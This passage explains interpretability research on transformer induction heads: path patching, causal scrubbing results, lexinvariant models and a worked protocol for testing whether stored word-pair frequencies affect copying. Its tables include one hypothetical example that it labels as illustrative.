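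Path patching avoids the problem by cutting routes between components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the model as a collection of routes from input to output, and give some routes the original text and the others a different text. Researchers could give the different text only to the route that runs from the first MLP straight to the output, while the induction head still received the MLP's normal output. If B's boost remained, it didn't come from that direct route, though it could still have come from later MLPs.

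The choice of replacement text affects the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they corrupted the input to one head with noise, but only to 88.0% when they replaced that input with a different number. They suggest that the head detects the presence of a number but not its value. A test for pair frequencies should therefore use a replacement text with the same tokens in a different order, so that only the pairing changes.

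### Adding the circuit to a bigram model

Removing a circuit tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, Chang and Bergen suggest starting with a bigram subnetwork, adding the circuit, and measuring how the predictions change. They released their subnetworks for this purpose.

For induction, researchers would add back a previous-token head and one or more induction heads. Without these heads, the prediction should depend almost entirely on the current token, so in a sequence A B … A, B should be about as probable after the second A as after the first. If the added heads raised B's probability only at the second A, they would be sufficient to copy B without the rest of the model. The heads' own weights could still store frequencies, however, because the test restores those weights in full.

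If the stripped-down model failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the heads were trained on a residual stream that many other components also wrote to. Without those components, the heads might receive vectors of the wrong size or direction.

### Causal scrubbing and its numbers

Redwood Research tested the two-head account of induction with a method called causal scrubbing. Researchers state which information a component is supposed to use, then replace the rest of its input with input from an unrelated text. If the account is complete, the model's average loss shouldn't change.

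In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, they applied the method to two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. They measured the loss only after tokens for which a simple copying rule usually predicts better than bigram statistics. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two heads received an unrelated text. The researchers then measured how much of this 0.053 gap each account restored:

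| Information that the account allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the basic two-head circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the actual attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
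| Three of those heads treated as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also a rough rule for when the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The last two rows restore slightly less than the fourth, but they make more specific claims about how the heads work.

The researchers concluded that the basic account was "quite incorrect" for these heads. But some of the researchers behind the induction-heads paper guessed the result roughly right when the team asked them, so they hadn't expected the basic circuit to explain everything.

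It is unclear how bad 35% is. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that the basic circuit is probably the best short description of these heads, but leaves open whether that description is mostly right with some details missing or covers only a small part of what the heads do. Redwood's appendix on the method, *Causal scrubbing*, warns that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and mainly helps in comparing losses.

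The separate columns help to explain the low total, because the errors in the three parts seem to compound. Multiplying 51%, 79% and 90% gives 36%, and in every row the product is within two points of the combined figure. The largest error in the basic account is in the queries, and much of it disappears once the account includes how other first-layer heads transform the current token. This error comes from an incomplete description of the wiring and has little to do with corpus statistics.

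The 79% result for keys is the most relevant to pair frequencies. In that test, the key at each position contains the token's predecessor but not the token itself. The plausibility term, which compares the current token with each candidate, therefore receives candidates from an unrelated text. The heads still provide most of their benefit, so a stored preference in that term can't explain most of that benefit on the tested tokens. The missing 21% could reflect such a preference, longer matches, or noise from the unrelated text. The test also leaves the values unchanged, so it doesn't rule out statistics in the copying table.

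High scores can mislead too. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that a wrong account can recover the full loss if it makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two accounts that always give the same output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss at each token. They studied a two-layer model of the same design on ordinary web text, without selecting tokens that favour copying. The basic circuit explained 28.2% of the two heads' effect. Adding more first-layer paths and longer matches raised this to 55.2%.

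Much of the remaining error came from tokens that had appeared earlier, whether or not the current token matched anything. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that one of the two induction heads also "parrots", attending to tokens according to how likely they were to recur within a training text. When they let that head's keys include the candidate token, the account explained 73.5%.

This is evidence that an induction head can contain corpus statistics. The attention patterns suggest that the head favours certain tokens in any context, which would require only one stored value per token, not a table of pairs. But the paths that the researchers added also carry the plausibility term, so the improvement from 55.2% to 73.5% could come partly from a preference for particular pairs. The experiment doesn't separate this from a preference for individual tokens.

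### Models that have no fixed tokens to count

Some models can't store pair frequencies because their tokens have no fixed vectors. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) gave each token a new random vector in every training sequence. A token kept its vector within a sequence, and the model used the same vectors for its output. The weights therefore couldn't store how often "York" follows "New".

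Averaged over the random vectors, such a model has exact relabelling symmetry:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every relabelling π

For example, it gives "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke", because one becomes the other if each letter is swapped consistently.

Huang and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on sequences of 512 tokens. With single characters as tokens, its perplexity fell to 3.38 by the end of the sequence, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap with an ordinary model closed much more slowly, since few tokens appear often enough in 512 positions for the model to infer their role. On artificial symbol-manipulation tasks, the character model was on average about four times as accurate as an ordinary one.

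However, besides copying, such a model can treat the text as a cipher, work out which symbol stands for which letter, and then apply what it learned about English. Huang and colleagues trained a small decoder on the model's internal activity, and by the end of a sequence the decoder identified the underlying characters with 99.6% precision.

A toy language from the same paper shows how this differs from induction. Its only possible sequences are "babbbb" and "ababab", and the model reads "abaa", in which the two letters may have been swapped. So far "a" has been followed once by "b" and once by "a", so the induction rule is undecided. But only a swapped "babbbb" fits, so the next letter must be "a". A model that predicts this has used stored knowledge of the language, even though it treats the two letters alike.

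If a whole model's predictions have relabelling symmetry, no token has its own entry, but the model can still recognise text by matching it to stored patterns. Symmetry in a single head's matching and copying tables is a stronger condition, because it leaves each table with only two values, one for pairs of the same token and one for pairs of different tokens.

Gaussian Match-and-Copy, the task that Gonon and colleagues designed, removes the language as well. Each sequence consists of independent random vectors, e₁ to e_T. The task picks a position t at random and gives the model a query and a target:

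query = C e(t) + noise

target = W e(t+1) + noise

The matrices C and W stay the same throughout training, so the model can learn them. The vector e(t) and its successor are new and independent each time, so the model has no pair frequency to store and no underlying text to decipher. It has to find the vector that correlates with the query and return the vector that follows it.

Transformers with 2 to 32 layers learned the task, and the scores for previous-token and induction heads rose to almost 1 as the loss fell. In the Omniglot test described earlier, the model with frozen attention layers reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed by a model trained from scratch. Several designs without attention performed much worse on the original task, even with 30 times as many training steps.

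These experiments show that transformers can learn to copy without any pair frequencies to store, but models trained on ordinary text may not copy that way. Ordinary text contains useful pair frequencies, so training can reduce the loss by storing them, by copying, or by combining the two in one head.

### One case from start to finish

Testing an ordinary model requires comparing word pairs that differ only in familiarity. For example, swapping the second words of "Hong Kong" and "Las Vegas" gives "Hong Vegas" and "Las Kong". These crossed pairs contain the same four words as the familiar ones.

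1. **Count.** Search the model's training corpus for all four pairs, including variants in spacing and capitals. If a crossed pair occurs, choose different words.
2. **Measure the baseline.** Place the two words apart in a string of random tokens that ends with the first word. Record the second word's logit relative to the vocabulary average.
3. **Measure copying.** Rearrange the string so that the two words are adjacent, and record the logit again. Repeat both steps with many random strings.
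4. **Compare.** Calculate how much each logit rose, then subtract the average rise for the crossed pairs from the average rise for the familiar ones.

The results might look like this:

| Pair | Words apart | Words adjacent | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Las Vegas | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Hong Vegas | −1 | 6 | 7 |
| Las Kong | −2 | 5 | 7 |

The pair effect is (6 + 8)/2 − (7 + 7)/2 = 0. "Vegas" is easier to copy than "Kong" in this example, but each word appears once in a familiar pair and once in a crossed pair, so the difference cancels. Similarly, for questions about which of two animals is bigger, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest adding the same questions with "smaller" to cancel any general preference for one animal's name.

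The baselines still differ by about 10, so stored statistics strongly affect the final prediction, but in this example they don't change how much copying from the prompt adds. If the two familiar pairs had risen by 8 and 10, the pair effect would be 2.

5. **Locate the effect.** Make the same comparison using only what the induction heads add directly to the logit. The possible outcomes are:

| Do crossed pairs rise? | Effect on the total logit | Effect in the heads' output | Conclusion |
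|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | If familiar pairs do rise, copying depends on stored pairs |
| Yes | No | No | No sign that pair frequency affects copying |
| Yes | Yes | No | Other components treat familiar copies differently |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The heads, or the vectors they read, contain pair information |
| Yes | No | Yes | The heads use pair information, but other components cancel it |

6. **Find its source.** If the effect is in the heads' output, replace the second word's contribution to the key with another word's, while keeping its stored predecessor and its value. If the effect disappears, it came from the plausibility term. If it remains, the copying table may contain it, or earlier layers may have joined "Hong" and "Kong" into one unit.
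7. **Check the heads.** Remove all the induction heads together with the other attention patterns fixed. If the crossed pairs still rise, another component is also copying.

Recognition probably doesn't explain the crossed pairs, because they never occur in the corpus and the tokens around them are random. Repeating the experiment in ordinary prose would show whether the result holds when the heads have richer cues, but recognition would be harder to rule out.

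### Why absence is harder to show

Researchers can show that a circuit is sufficient for copying by isolating it and demonstrating that it copies on a stated set of inputs, but to show that pair frequencies play no part, they would have to rule out an effect for every pair, in every context, through every route. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly note that, with path patching, proving even a correct account would require testing all possible inputs.

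A result of zero also has limited precision. Suppose researchers repeat the worked case with 400 sets of four words and find an average pair effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 2 between sets. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.2, so familiarity could still change the odds that copying gives a token by about 22% on average, and by much more for particular pairs.

Random sampling can easily miss rare exceptions. If a million randomly chosen token pairs show no effect, up to about three in a million could still have one, at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion pairs, so up to about 7,600 could be exceptions. These could include many of the most common phrases in English, which a model is most likely to have stored. Researchers should therefore test common pairs heavily instead of choosing pairs uniformly.

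Researchers could run a more complete check using the weights, by calculating every entry in a head's plausibility table and comparing all 2.5 billion token pairs with the corpus counts. But this table describes only what the head reads directly from the embeddings. In a deep model, the head also reads the output of many earlier components, which changes with the text.

Tracing all those routes would require a nearly complete account of the model. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks' mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision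 for Interpretability*.

Researchers can still set an upper limit on the effect of pair frequency. They might show, for example, that it changes an induction head's boost by less than 0.2 on average across the 10,000 most common pairs in ordinary prose. This narrower claim doesn't require a complete account of the model, and another group could check it.
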